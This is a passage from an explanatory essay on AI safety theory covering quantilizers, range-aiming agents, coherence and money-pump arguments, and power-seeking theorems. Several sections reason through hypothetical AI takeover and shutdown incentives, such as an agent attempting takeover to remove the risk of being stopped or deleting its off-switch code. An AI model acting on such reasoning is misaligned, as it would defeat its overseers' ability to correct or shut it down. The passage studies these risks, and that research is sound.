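The quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed while at MIRI, builds in such a leaning. It works as follows.

1. Start with a base distribution, which gives each action a probability. This could be how likely a person would be to take that action.
2. Rank the actions by expected utility.
3. Go down the list from the top until the actions cover a fraction $q$ of the total probability.
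4. Pick one of these at random, in proportion to its probability in the base distribution.

With $q$ = 0.1, the agent picks at random from the top 10% of what a person might do. With $q$ = 1, it imitates people, and as $q$ approaches 0, it tends toward choosing the best action a person has any chance of taking.

The attraction is that this puts a limit on harm that the utility function overlooks. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out the proof. Write $D(a)$ for the probability of action $a$ in the base distribution and $Q(a)$ for the probability that the quantilizer takes it. Actions below the cut-off have $Q(a) = 0$, and those above it have $Q(a) = D(a)/q$, because step 4 rescales a fraction $q$ of the probability up to 1. An action right at the cut-off gets whatever probability is left, which is never more than $D(a)/q$. So for any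 hidden cost $c(a)$ that is never negative,

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a)$$

The expected cost of using the quantilizer is at most $1/q$ times the expected cost of acting like the people it copies.

Suppose that one person in a million, asked to restock the paperclip drawer, would commit a fraud that costs the company a million dollars, and that nobody else would do any damage. The expected cost of asking a person is then one dollar. If the fraud brings in the most paperclips, it will be in the top tenth of the list, and a 0.1-quantilizer will commit it with a probability of one in 100,000, for an expected cost of ten dollars. For a 0.01-quantilizer, the expected cost is 100 dollars. A maximizer would commit the fraud every time and cost the company a million. The quantilizer's expected cost is limited even though nobody told it that fraud is bad.

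MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, says that quantilizing is the best strategy among those that keep costs low in this way. It also explains how a quantilizer might avoid Armstrong's problem. Building a maximizer may be an excellent way to pass a threshold, but if that action is very unlikely under the base distribution, the quantilizer will hardly ever take it.

The quantilizer's safety then depends on the base distribution. If people routinely do something harmful to get paperclips, the quantilizer will do it too, perhaps ten times as often. A language model trained to predict human writing is a convenient base distribution, since one can sample a hundred of its answers and choose at random from the best ten. But people also write fiction, so the model's predictions of what a person would do may include what people do in thrillers. Taylor also found that quantilizers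 do badly when they make repeated choices. The factor of $1/q$ applies to each choice, so ten choices with $q$ = 0.1 could make a disastrous sequence up to ten billion times as likely as under the base distribution.

Carey found a further limit. The guarantee works when actions may be far worse than their scores suggest but can't be better by more than a fixed amount. If they can be far better but worse only by a limited amount, pure imitation or pure maximizing gives a stronger guarantee. Carey also tried quantilizers on three simple simulated tasks in which the score differed from what the designer wanted. In one, a pinball game, an agent could score highly by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The maximizing agents exploited the score in all three tasks, and the quantilizers outperformed them. Compared with plain imitation, quantilizers did clearly better only in a task where a simulated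 robot has to hop forward. They did somewhat worse in the other two, including the pinball game, the only task where the theory guaranteed anything. Because these results are mixed and come from small games, the theoretical bound is still the main reason to take quantilizers seriously.

### Aiming for a range

Jobst Heitzig, a mathematician at a research institute in Potsdam, goes further and argues that powerful AI systems should not optimize anything. His reason, given in *My lab's small AI safety agenda*, is that nobody can specify human welfare well enough for a powerful AI to optimize it safely. He objects to quantilizers too, because he thinks they still maximize a modified reward.

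Heitzig's alternative is an agent that aims for a range. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024), which he co-wrote, gives the example of buying ten pieces of fruit, any mixture of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each. The agent tracks three totals (apples, oranges and money spent) and must make their expected values fall inside the permitted set. It uses a model of its environment to work out which expected totals it can still reach. It then chooses an action and a target for the remaining steps so that the average result stays inside the set, and after seeing what happened it continues with the new target. Often several actions will do, so the designers can have the agent prefer the more cautious ones. The method is guaranteed to work only if the model of the environment is right.

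An expected total can be misleading, though. Suppose an agent has to buy an expected 95 to 105 paperclips from the two suppliers in the earlier example. It can meet the target by ordering the certain 100 from supplier A. It can also meet it by ordering from supplier B with probability 0.8 and otherwise doing nothing, since B's expected total is 125 and 0.8 × 125 = 100. But the second plan leaves the agent with no paperclips 60% of the time. Ruling out that plan requires an extra criterion or a target for the chance of success.

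A target for the chance of success could bring back the problem of the broom if the target were "as high as possible". To avoid this, Heitzig proposes setting the desired probability well below 100%. An agent asked for a 95% chance of a full cauldron has no reason to work on raising that chance from 99.9% to 99.99%. But people must then accept some failures that the agent could have prevented.

Seth Herd, who commented on Heitzig's agenda, thinks that the focus on maximizing is a distraction, and that any highly competent agent with goals unlike ours is dangerous. In his view, a world that is 10% paperclips and otherwise full of things we don't care about would be no better than one that is all paperclips. Heitzig replied that people might have a chance of surviving in the 10% world, and that he had not yet seen a formal argument that agents which don't maximize would be just as likely to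 seek power. Turner's theorem partly provides one, but it assumes an agent that picks at random among acceptable outcomes, whereas Heitzig's agents can use safety criteria to choose.

### Would seizing resources help?

Another objection is that, even if the agent maximizes, taking over the planet might not serve a narrow goal. Suppose the goal is to make exactly ten million paperclips every year. Seizing the Earth's resources to recount the paperclips could cause an unforeseen geological disaster or provoke human resistance. Both may be unlikely, but each is surely more likely than a miscount that thousands of recounts have missed, and either could ruin next year's production.

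In the earlier calculation, the chance of an error after 32 units of checking is about one in 32 million, so seizing every resource on Earth can't reduce it by more than that. Seizure is worth it to the agent only if the chance that it backfires is less than one in 32 million. No AI that people could plausibly stop would meet that condition.

The objection works for the yearly goal because the agent always has next year's paperclips to lose. It is much weaker for an order of one million paperclips with no deadline. Once the paperclips probably exist, the agent loses very little by being shut down, so it can take risks to become more certain that it has filled the order.

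When an agent is too strong to be stopped, resistance is a small risk to it, and later interference by people becomes the larger one. If the chance that people will shut it down is one in 1,000 each year, the chance over a century is nearly 10%. An agent with a yearly quota would then do better to attempt a takeover that has a 1% chance of failing and would remove the danger for good. An agent with an order due today has only about a three in a million chance of being shut down before the deadline, so the same takeover would make it more likely to fail. A recurring goal with no end date can therefore be more dangerous than a single order, even though each year's quota is modest.

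One possible way to remove the incentive is to write an off switch into the goal. According to Soares, an agent that is rewarded for being suspended once someone presses the switch has a reason to influence whether anyone presses it. If the rewards are adjusted so that the agent is indifferent to whether the switch is pressed, it acts as though nobody ever will press it, and it would then be willing to delete the code that connects the switch. In 2017 he knew of no solution.

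Herd applied similar reasoning to an AI whose goal is to make a billion paperclips. The AI might eliminate humanity to maximize its odds of success, or it might decide that making some improvements to the paperclip business would give it the best odds.

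## Does consistency force an agent to maximize expected utility?

Satisficers, quantilizers and agents that aim for a range make people safer only if they stay as designed. Armstrong thought a satisficer might turn itself into a maximizer, and coherence arguments offer a more general reason to expect capable agents to do so. If failing to maximize expected utility leads to needless losses, an agent able to notice them would presumably start maximizing, whatever its designers intended.

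The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He wrote that a system can always represent its preferences by the expectation of a utility function unless it has "vulnerabilities" that cost it resources without benefit. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, wrote what became the standard reference on the subject. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), reduced the argument to two premises and a conclusion before attacking it:

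1. There are theorems showing that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless one can represent it as maximizing expected utility.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So one will be able to represent sufficiently advanced AI agents as maximizing expected utility.

A strategy is dominated if the agent could have followed another one that is not worse in any respect the agent cares about and is better in at least one.

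### Paying to go in a circle

Yudkowsky's first example is someone who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. Suppose this person starts with a mushroom slice and a dollar, and will pay a cent for any swap to a slice they prefer.

| Trade | Slice afterwards | Money left |
|---|---|---|
| none yet | mushroom | $1.00 |
| mushroom for pineapple | pineapple | $0.99 |
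| pineapple for onion | onion | $0.98 |
| onion for mushroom | mushroom | $0.97 |

After 33 rounds they hold the same mushroom slice and one cent. Philosophers call this a money pump. The person would have done better, by their own standards, to refuse every trade. No utility function fits their preferences, because onion would need a higher number than pineapple, pineapple than mushroom, and mushroom than onion.

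The cent can stand for anything the agent could have used elsewhere. In Omohundro's version, someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley and San Francisco to San Jose wastes time on taxi rides between them. Any consistent ranking stops the circling, so the argument gives no reason to prefer a particular city or pizza.

Someone with circular preferences who sees all three trades coming can refuse the first, but other money pumps work even on people with foresight. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, note that an earlier pump already worked on people who reason backward from the last trade. Its weakness was assuming that people keep trusting their own future rationality even at points they could reach only by acting irrationally. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz use decision problems that avoid this weakness. Someone with circular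 preferences could still escape by refusing, as a rule, any trade that would complete a circle, though they might then miss trades they would otherwise want.

### The four axioms

An agent must do more than avoid circular preferences to be an expected-utility maximizer. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out which conditions are enough. Their theorem is about preferences between lotteries, which are lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each. $A \succsim B$ means the agent likes $A$ at least as much as $B$, and $A \succ B$ means it strictly prefers $A$. The lottery $pA + (1-p)C$ gives $A$ with probability $p$ and $C$ otherwise, and $p$ and $q$ lie strictly between 0 and 1.

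| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The agent can compare any two lotteries. | $A \succsim B$ or $B \succsim A$ |
| Transitivity | Its comparisons carry over from one pair to the next. | If $A \succsim B$ and $B \succsim C$, then $A \succsim C$ |
| Independence | Mixing the same third lottery into both options doesn't change which one it prefers. | If $A \succ B$, then $pA + (1-p)C \succ pB + (1-p)C$ |
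| Continuity | It will risk a bad outcome for a good one if the risk is small enough, but not if the risk is too large. | If $A \succ B \succ C$, then for some $p$ and $q$, $pA + (1-p)C \succ B \succ qA + (1-q)C$ |

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function for which

$$A \succsim B \iff EU(A) \ge EU(B)$$

Doubling every utility, or adding a million to each, gives the same choices, so the numbers have no meaning beyond the choices they represent. The theorem also doesn't cover losses, so the coherence argument requires showing separately that an agent that breaks the axioms will lose something.

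Yudkowsky does this for independence by adapting the Allais paradox, an experiment on how people choose between gambles. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million. Most also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. If the utility of getting nothing is 0, the first preference means $u(\$1\text{m}) > 0.9\,u(\$5\text{m})$. The second means $0.5\,u(\$1\text{m}) < 0.45\,u(\$5\text{m})$, and doubling both sides gives $u(\$1\text{m}) < 0.9\,u(\$5\text{m})$, which contradicts the first.

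The pump uses a switch with two settings. Setting A gives a certain $1 million, and setting B gives the 90% chance of $5 million. The switch starts at A, and a coin toss will decide whether the person gets to play. Before the toss, A amounts to a 50% chance of $1 million and B to a 45% chance of $5 million, so the person pays a cent to move the switch to B. If the coin allows them to play, A is a certain $1 million again, so they pay another cent to move the switch back. If it doesn't, they have spent a cent for nothing. Either way, they would have lost no money if they had left the switch at A.

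Continuity is harder to defend. Suppose an agent prefers a full drawer of paperclips to an empty one and an empty drawer to an office fire, and won't accept any risk of fire, however small, to fill the drawer. If it also prefers a full drawer and one cent less to an empty drawer, it will pay that cent to avoid even a one-in-a-billion risk of fire. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, points out that this is not a money pump, because the agent gets something it wants for its cent. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the most thorough defence of the axioms, claims to have compelling money pumps only for the other three. The lack of one for continuity does limited damage to the wider argument, since theorists have models of choice that don't require it.

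### What the cited theorems prove

Thornley reviewed the results that writers on AI safety had called coherence theorems and found none showing that an agent that fails to maximize expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies.

| Result | What it establishes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker and Jeffrey | An agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms chooses as if it were maximizing expected utility | Losses |
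| Dutch book arguments | Someone whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept bets that together guarantee a loss | Preferences |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms work like probabilities | Preferences and losses |
| Complete class theorem | A policy is undominated if and only if it maximizes expected utility for some probability distribution that rules out none of the possible circumstances | Agents whose preferences are incomplete or intransitive |

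In Yudkowsky's terms, someone who gives a coin a 60% chance of heads and a 70% chance of tails is vulnerable to a Dutch book, a set of trades that guarantees a loss. They would value a promise of 0.8 apples if heads and 0.8 if tails at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples, so they will trade a whole apple for it and end up with 0.8 apples however the coin lands. This is a good reason to have consistent beliefs, but an agent with consistent beliefs can still have preferences that no utility function fits.

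Yudkowsky considered the complete class theorem the real argument, but admitted that he didn't know how to reduce it to a simple demonstration. He also wrote in a footnote that nothing in his essay was strictly a coherence theorem, and that his examples were intuitive arguments that one ought to exist. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who reviewed the essay on LessWrong, complained that many critics knew only the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, which takes probabilities as given, whereas some of the other theorems derive them from the agent's choices. But he had doubts about the theorems too, since they assume that the agent has resources, such as money or energy, to spend on what it wants. He thought the case for expected utility rested on so many results supporting the same conclusion, and that nobody had yet found the right theorem.

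Several commenters objected that Thornley was disputing a name. One said that the cited theorems were real and obviously had to do with coherence. He compared the title to announcing that there are no impossibility theorems about voting because the assumptions of the most famous one, Arrow's theorem, don't always hold. Thornley answered that people may use the name as they like, but the first premise of the argument is still false. The same commenter thought that hardly anyone believed every advanced AI must maximize expected utility, since a powerful AI could break an axiom in some trivial case that never comes up. Thornley said his target was a weaker claim, that any agent that can't be represented as an expected utility maximizer would pursue a dominated strategy in at least one situation.

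The complaint about the title is fair, but it doesn't affect the argument. People had cited the complete class theorem as though it covered every agent, but it assumes that preferences are complete.

### When an agent can't compare two things

An agent that has to choose between two options may neither prefer one nor be indifferent between them. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and preferences with such a gap are incomplete. Making one option slightly better distinguishes a gap from indifference. Someone indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will take the first pot if it contains eleven. But someone with a preferential gap between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still prefer neither when the egg comes with an extra dollar.

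Ruth Chang, another philosopher, suggested a pump for such agents, and Gustafsson later discussed it. Let A be the egg, A-minus the egg with a charge of one dollar, and B the album. The agent prefers A to A-minus and has a gap between B and each of them. It knows in advance that it will face these choices:

1. It can take A, or give A up and go on to a second choice.
2. At the second choice, it can take B or A-minus.

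The agent doesn't prefer A to B, so it may give up A. It doesn't prefer B to A-minus either, so it may then take A-minus and end up a dollar worse off than if it had taken A.

But nothing forces the agent to do this, and Thornley proposes a policy that prevents it. Under this policy, the agent never chooses an option it ranks below one it has already turned down. If it gives up A, it will refuse A-minus and take B. It therefore ends up with either A or B, and it ranks neither below the other.

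Thornley shows that the policy never makes the agent act against its own preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance what its options will be, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent turned down A and must now choose between X and Y. The policy forbids X because X is worse than A, so the agent has to take Y even though it prefers X. Since its preferences are transitive, Y must also be worse than A. An agent that saw this coming would have taken A in the first place.

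A commenter pointed out a case where the policy goes wrong. Suppose an agent turns down 100 certain paperclips from supplier A for an even chance of 250 from supplier B, and gets none. If supplier A then offers 99, the policy would make the agent refuse, because it had turned down 100 earlier. Thornley accepted the point and reworded the policy so that it applies only if no uncertainty has been resolved in the meantime.

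Requiring advance knowledge is a bigger concession. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C but has a preferential gap between A and C. If it picks C over A, it will pay a cent to trade up to B and another to trade up to A, ending up with A but two cents poorer than if it had picked A at first. An agent that expects the later offers will start with A. But an AI agent dealing with strangers will often not know what they will offer next. Thornley came to doubt that one should assume such knowledge when predicting what advanced AI will do, and allowed that there may be reason to expect transitive preferences after all.

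### Attempts to close the gap

Gustafsson has a stronger pump for completeness, in which the agent's preferences compel it to take the losing path at every step. It assumes that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach. Once the agent can take A-minus, A is gone, so taking A-minus can't be irrational. But giving up A and then taking A-minus is irrational as a whole, and Gustafsson holds that any irrational sequence must contain an irrational choice, so the mistake must be giving up A. In general, an agent must therefore take A whenever the alternative is a choice between A-minus and B, and he uses this rule to build the pump.

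Thornley replies that Gustafsson is arguing about what rationality requires, whereas the coherence argument is a prediction about AI. The prediction holds only if advanced agents ignore options they have already turned down. They have no obvious reason to, since remembering those options protects them from money pumps without requiring them to give up anything they want, apart from some memory. Gustafsson's money-pump arguments for transitivity and independence also assume completeness, so they don't apply to an agent with gaps in its preferences.

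In 2019 Wentworth described an agent that prefers anchovy pizza when it has anchovy and mushroom when it has mushroom, and so never trades either way. He argued that such an agent wasn't necessarily exploitable. His rule was to trade only for something strictly better, which protects the agent from ending up with A-minus. But Thornley noticed that if the agent could trade A for B and then B for A-plus, the egg with an extra dollar, it would refuse the first trade and miss the dollar. Wentworth reversed his view in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), written with David Lorell, which argues that incomplete preferences do imply a dominated strategy.

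Later in 2023, Petersen answered them in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, which presents theorems to show that agents with incomplete preferences need not play strictly dominated strategies. The result matters in practice because Thornley's proposal for AI that lets people shut it down relies on preferential gaps, and would stop working if capable agents tended to lose them.

Agents might lose their incomplete preferences even without a money pump. Each option an agent turns down restricts what Thornley's policy allows it to choose later, a narrowing that people in this debate call "trammelling". For example, once the agent has picked A over B, it must treat a slightly worse version of B as worse than A. Thornley accepts that after enough varied choices, the agent would have to act as if its preferences were complete, but this could take a very long time or never happen. A commenter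 on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* argued that Petersen's proposal "just frontloads all the trammelling" instead of removing it.

This matters to anyone who only wants to predict an agent's behavior from the outside. Bales, who aims to model how AI behaves, suspects that the money-pump argument for completeness succeeds for that purpose, though he doesn't argue the point in detail.

### Yudkowsky's rock

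Yudkowsky replied to Thornley in the comments, offering to supply the missing theorem. Whenever an agent couldn't compare two goods, he would swap them in whichever direction helped him complete a cycle of trades, and the agent would have no reason to object. This works on an indifferent agent, but an agent following Thornley's policy objects when a swap would leave it with something worse than it had given up earlier.

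He then compared such agents to a rock, which no one can exploit because it wants nothing, and asked for an example of something powerful that steers the future, isn't dominated and can't be modelled as a maximizer. Thornley replied that one can model a rock as indifferent between everything, so its preferences are complete. He offered the example of an arbitrarily powerful agent whose options include A, A-minus and B. Yudkowsky asked what such an agent would do in particular situations, and added that an agent is also dominated if it passes up free money. Another commenter answered that someone who can't rank an apple against a banana will still trade the apple for a banana and $10,000.

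Yudkowsky's request was reasonable, because describing a consistent set of preferences on paper falls far short of producing a working agent. People are the best available examples, since they often have preferential gaps and still get a good deal done.

Other commenters looked for a weaker theorem. Nau, in *The shape of incomplete preferences* (2006), had shown that dropping completeness from a standard set of axioms replaces the single expected utility with a set of them. Suppose one utility function gives the egg 10, the egg with the charge 9 and the album 5, and another gives them 5, 4 and 10. The agent prefers one option to another only if both functions rank it higher, like a committee that needs a unanimous vote. Both functions rank the egg above the egg with the charge, but they disagree about how the album compares with either, which produces the gap.

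Such an agent can still be dangerous. If every member of the committee wants more paperclips, so does the agent, and a gap in its preferences between eggs and albums doesn't limit how many it makes. Gaps make an agent safer only if designers can put them in the right place, such as between an early shutdown and a late one.

### Would a capable agent bother?

The remaining premise is that advanced AI will avoid dominated strategies. In its favour, Bales notes that developers will work hard to make AI competent, that they will keep only the most capable systems, and that AI will help to improve AI. Since getting exploited is a kind of incompetence, all of this should make it less likely.

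Bales doubts that competitive pressure would make an agent fully consistent. Companies face strong competitive pressure, yet many boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. Alice and Bob may prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol Y to Z, and Carol and Alice Z to X, even if each member's own preferences are consistent. Presumably these cycles rarely do much harm, or voting has advantages that make up for them. Bales offers this only as a suggestive example, since nobody designs a company to be a perfect reasoner.

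His other reasons are that satisfying the axioms brings little benefit and takes a lot of computation. A money pump is a threat only if someone knows the agent's preferences, wants to exploit them and has the goods to trade. Most real exploitation uses lies, threats or better information, which satisfying the axioms doesn't protect against. As an agent's picture of the world becomes more detailed, maximizing expected utility exactly soon takes too much computation, and developers could use the same effort to teach the agent about financial markets instead.

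Even an agent that could make its successor's preferences consistent might not want to. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a consistent successor has to lack one of these preferences. A successor that prefers A to C, for example, would pay to swap C for A, which the original agent considers worse than C.

Bales concludes that the pressure to avoid exploitation will make advanced AI more like an expected-utility maximizer than it would otherwise have been, especially in situations that it often meets and in which others are likely to exploit it. This is weaker than the original conclusion but more plausible, and it fits the part of the first premise that still holds. Circular preferences expose an agent to losses if it can't foresee the next offer, and so do some other failures of transitivity. But an agent can avoid these losses and still have preferences that no single utility function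 captures. Bales also argues that we could learn little from the original conclusion by itself, because one can describe any behaviour as maximizing some utility function.

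## What maximizing expected utility does and does not say about an agent's goals

Even if the coherence arguments worked completely and every capable agent maximized the expected value of some utility function, those agents might look nothing like the paperclip maximizer. The axioms don't limit what a utility function can be about, as Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, showed in 2018 with a simple construction.

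### A utility function for any behavior

Take a robot that lies on the floor and twitches. Let $h$ be everything that has happened so far and $a$ the action the robot takes next. Shah's utility function is

$$U(h,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the robot's program would take action } a \text{ after history } h \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The robot scores 1 at every step, and any other behavior would score less, so it maximizes this function. So does an agent that always takes the option labeled "A".

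The construction needs one change. Suppose the program makes the robot switch itself off after ten minutes. A robot that skipped this step would miss one point but gain one at every later step, so it would score higher than a robot that followed the program. A researcher who co-wrote an earlier paper with the same construction pointed out that a robot should get no more points once it departs from the program. Switching off then gives the highest score.

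Shah concluded that we can't infer whether an agent has goals in the ordinary sense just from knowing that it maximizes expected utility. He still thought people would probably build agents with goals. He objected that others presented the danger as a consequence of a theorem, when it rested on assumptions about what people will build.

Yudkowsky replied that this missed how the argument works in practice. If training grades an AI on outcomes, it will penalize strategies that go around in circles, even if some exotic preference could justify them. Another commenter thought this combined two separate claims. The first is that training will produce AI that cares about outcomes, and the second is that agents that care about outcomes will come to look like maximizers. Only the second is a coherence argument. He imagined a pretend stock market for teenagers who want the prices to show funny numbers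 and don't care about finishing with the most fake money. Many easy profits would go untaken. Someone answered that these players would soon run out of money and leave the market to those who trade consistently. That is a fair point about markets, but whether something similar happens to an AI depends on what its developers reward.

### End states and whole histories

Ordinary requests also involve more than outcomes. Suppose the office manager tells an agent to make ten paperclips by five o'clock, but to ask before starting and stop when done. A utility function can assign numbers to end states, here the world at five o'clock, or to whole histories, which include everything the agent did along the way.

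A utility function over end states assigns 1 if, at five o'clock, there are ten clips in the box, the manager's approval is on file and the machine is off. A utility function over histories assigns 1 only if the agent asks for approval, gets it, makes ten clips and then does nothing more.

| What the agent does | End-state utility | History utility |
|---|---|---|
| Asks, hears yes, makes ten clips, stops | 1 | 1 |
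| Makes ten clips, asks, hears yes, stops | 1 | 0 |
| Asks, hears yes, makes ten clips, recounts them until just before five, stops | 1 | 0 |

Both versions satisfy all the axioms, because an agent can assign any utilities to outcomes and then average them by probability. A preference for making ten clips, asking first and then stopping is therefore as consistent as a preference for turning every atom in the galaxy into paperclips. An agent that cares only about the end state has the familiar reason to recount the clips until the deadline, but an agent with the history version would fail at its goal by recounting.

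*Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) gives the example of someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. They end up where they started with less money, but the airline has not used them as a money pump, because they wanted the trip.

Writing utilities over histories doesn't make an agent safe. The office manager's version doesn't specify how to score a refusal. If a refusal scores 0, the agent gains by talking the manager into saying yes. If it scores 1, the agent gains by asking in a way that invites a no, since a refusal is certain to count as success and making ten clips might go wrong. "Then stop" also doesn't limit what the agent does before it makes the first clip, so it could spend the whole day building a better counting machine. A designer can close each of these gaps by adding to the function, but has to notice them first.

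### When a goal is the best description

Replying to Shah, Fernandez accepted that every behavior maximizes some utility function but argued that what matters is whether treating a system as a maximizer is the best way to predict it. One could predict the twitching robot with a program that prints "twitch" over and over. A program that models the whole universe and works out which action best satisfies Shah's utility function would be much longer and no more accurate. With a chess program, however, it is far easier to predict its moves by asking what one would do to win than by working through its code by hand. Fernandez proposed that a system is goal-directed when describing it as a maximizer is the efficient way to predict it, and he expected most such systems to seek things like computing power and survival.

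Shah answered that this test depends on how much the observer knows. Many of his relatives treat their laptops as pursuing goals because they have no better model, and they are right not to worry that the laptops will take over the world. Fernandez's second version of the test, which uses the length of the shortest program that predicts the system's behavior, mostly avoids this objection because it doesn't depend on what a particular person understands. But an agent that asks first, makes ten clips and then stops also has a short description in terms of a goal. It would count as goal-directed without having any use for extra computers, so the step from "goal-directed" to "power-seeking" needs its own argument.

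### The pressure towards consistency

Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, objected that Shah was discussing what is logically possible, when the important question is what is likely. She compared two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy there, while the other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. Both cars look the same to an observer, but only the second is likely to drive off. Similarly, some utility function always fits an agent's behavior, but an agent whose actual preferences conflict has a reason to change them.

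Her example is an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays a dollar more a week than at the start and can't go to the morning classes. The assistant may only want to agree to things, in which case it has done nothing wrong by its own standards. But if it wants the user to have both a good membership and more money, and weighs the two differently each time, it is wasting the user's money.

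Grace thinks the agent itself, its makers or competition may remove this kind of waste. She expects the reformed agent to resemble the old one, with less internal conflict. An agent that sometimes trades ten blue balls for a red one and sometimes fifteen will probably settle on about twelve, and is very unlikely to start wanting to ride a dolphin. It will also get more done, because conflicting goals hold an agent back, just as two people who want to go to different places won't get far if they keep swapping the driver's seat. So she thinks consistency tends to make agents more goal-directed, and therefore at least slightly more dangerous.

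The pressure toward consistency may be weak. Grace points out that people still make inconsistent choices in the Allais paradox after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution, though she adds that computers have quickly done other things that took evolution that long. A commenter suggested that an agent could adopt an easy fix against one money pump, which would leave it little reason to reform the rest of its preferences. An agent with nothing like preferences has no internal pressure to become consistent. In the discussion that followed, Grace and Shah largely agreed that consistency can turn weak goals into strong ones but doesn't give goals to an agent that has none. Neither claimed to know how strong the effect is.

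Her account also gives the office manager some reassurance. An agent that already consistently prefers ten clips and asking first has no conflict to resolve, so this pressure will not turn it into a paperclip maximizer. The risk comes when its preference for asking is inconsistent. Suppose it sometimes skips asking when the delay would mean 20 fewer clips, but sometimes asks when the delay would mean 50 fewer. It could become consistent by always asking, or by asking only when the delay would lose, say, 30 clips or fewer. Only the first option keeps the rule of asking first, and which one an agent adopts depends on how it was built and who corrects it.

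Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, doubted that anyone knows what it means for a real agent to be a coherent maximizer. If preferences are just patterns in behavior, Shah's construction applies again. If they are something inside the agent, nobody has said what. He compared expected utility to the health points of characters in computer games. Health points obviously have something to do with health, and one can prove theorems about them, but a doctor who designed an artificial liver to maximize health points would do badly. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that a theorem showing doctors how to use health points to decide whom to treat first would still be a great advance. Ngo agreed that it might help with triage, but not with understanding a liver, and he thought a theory of goals needs to deal with things like concepts, instincts and desires. His objection doesn't undermine Grace's gym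 example, since one can see the waste there without a full theory of preferences. But it makes it hard to say how far the same reasoning extends to an agent whose inner workings nobody understands.

### Do most goals favor gathering power?

Someone who accepts all this can still argue that an agent with almost any goal would benefit from gathering power. The best-known theorem supporting this argument, from *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), is the counterpart for maximizers of Turner's result about satisficers. The paper models the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions that move the agent between them, and a reward for each state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it is optimal if no other policy collects more reward.

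In their main example, the agent can enter a shutdown state that it can never leave, or go into one of two rooms. The left room has one state where it can stay for good, and the right room has two. Suppose the agent cares about its average reward in the long run. The argument that it will usually avoid shutdown goes like this:

1. Take any assignment of rewards that makes shutdown the best place to end up.
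2. Swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of the states in the right room.
3. The agent now does best to go to the right room and stay on.
4. Every assignment that favors shutdown therefore has a partner that favors staying on, so shutdown is best in at most about half of all the rearrangements.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* uses the three states available for swapping to raise the share of rearrangements that favor avoiding shutdown to at least three-quarters. This share rises with the number of places to go. The same paper suggests that perhaps only one in a million reward functions would make dying immediately the best choice for Pac-Man.

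Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. For a state $s$ it is

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

Here $R$ is a reward function drawn from some range, $\mathbb{E}_R$ is the average over that range, and $V^*_R$ is the most reward the agent can collect from $s$ onwards. The discount rate $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of its value a reward keeps for each step the agent waits. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent can't change the reward for the state it is already in, and the fraction in front keeps the total on the scale of a single reward. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has power 1/2. A state in the right room has power 2/3, because the agent can pick the better of two random rewards.

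The proof is sound, but it covers only agents that behave optimally in a finite world they can see completely. As in the satisficer result, every rearrangement counts equally, however unlikely anyone is to choose it. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that such agents would accumulate resources at others' expense. Their model also assigns rewards to states, so it can't represent "ask first" unless the state records whether the agent asked.

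### Useful to have, or worth pursuing?

Arguments that agents will seek power often start from the fact that power would be useful to them. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, objects that we can infer little from this about what an agent will pursue. Being a billionaire would help him with many of his aims, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, also argues that Bostrom's case requires an account of what promoting a goal means.

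Gallow grants the most alarming assumption, that a superintelligent agent, whom he calls Sia, has desires sampled at random from all possible desires. He then asks which options she is more likely to choose than if she picked at random. Given two options, she is equally likely to prefer either. With three or more, he finds a few biases in her choices.

One is towards options that leave less to chance. Suppose Sia can choose an act with a certain result or either of two acts with two equally likely results each. If the strengths of her desires for the results are drawn independently from the same bell curve, she will choose the certain act about 37% of the time and each of the others about 32%. An average of two random numbers is less likely to be extreme than a single one, so the certain act is more often the best, and also more often the worst. The effect is small, and it doesn't obviously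 favor gathering power. Gallow notes that Sia can't be sure what she would choose after making herself more intelligent, so self-improvement may leave more to chance.

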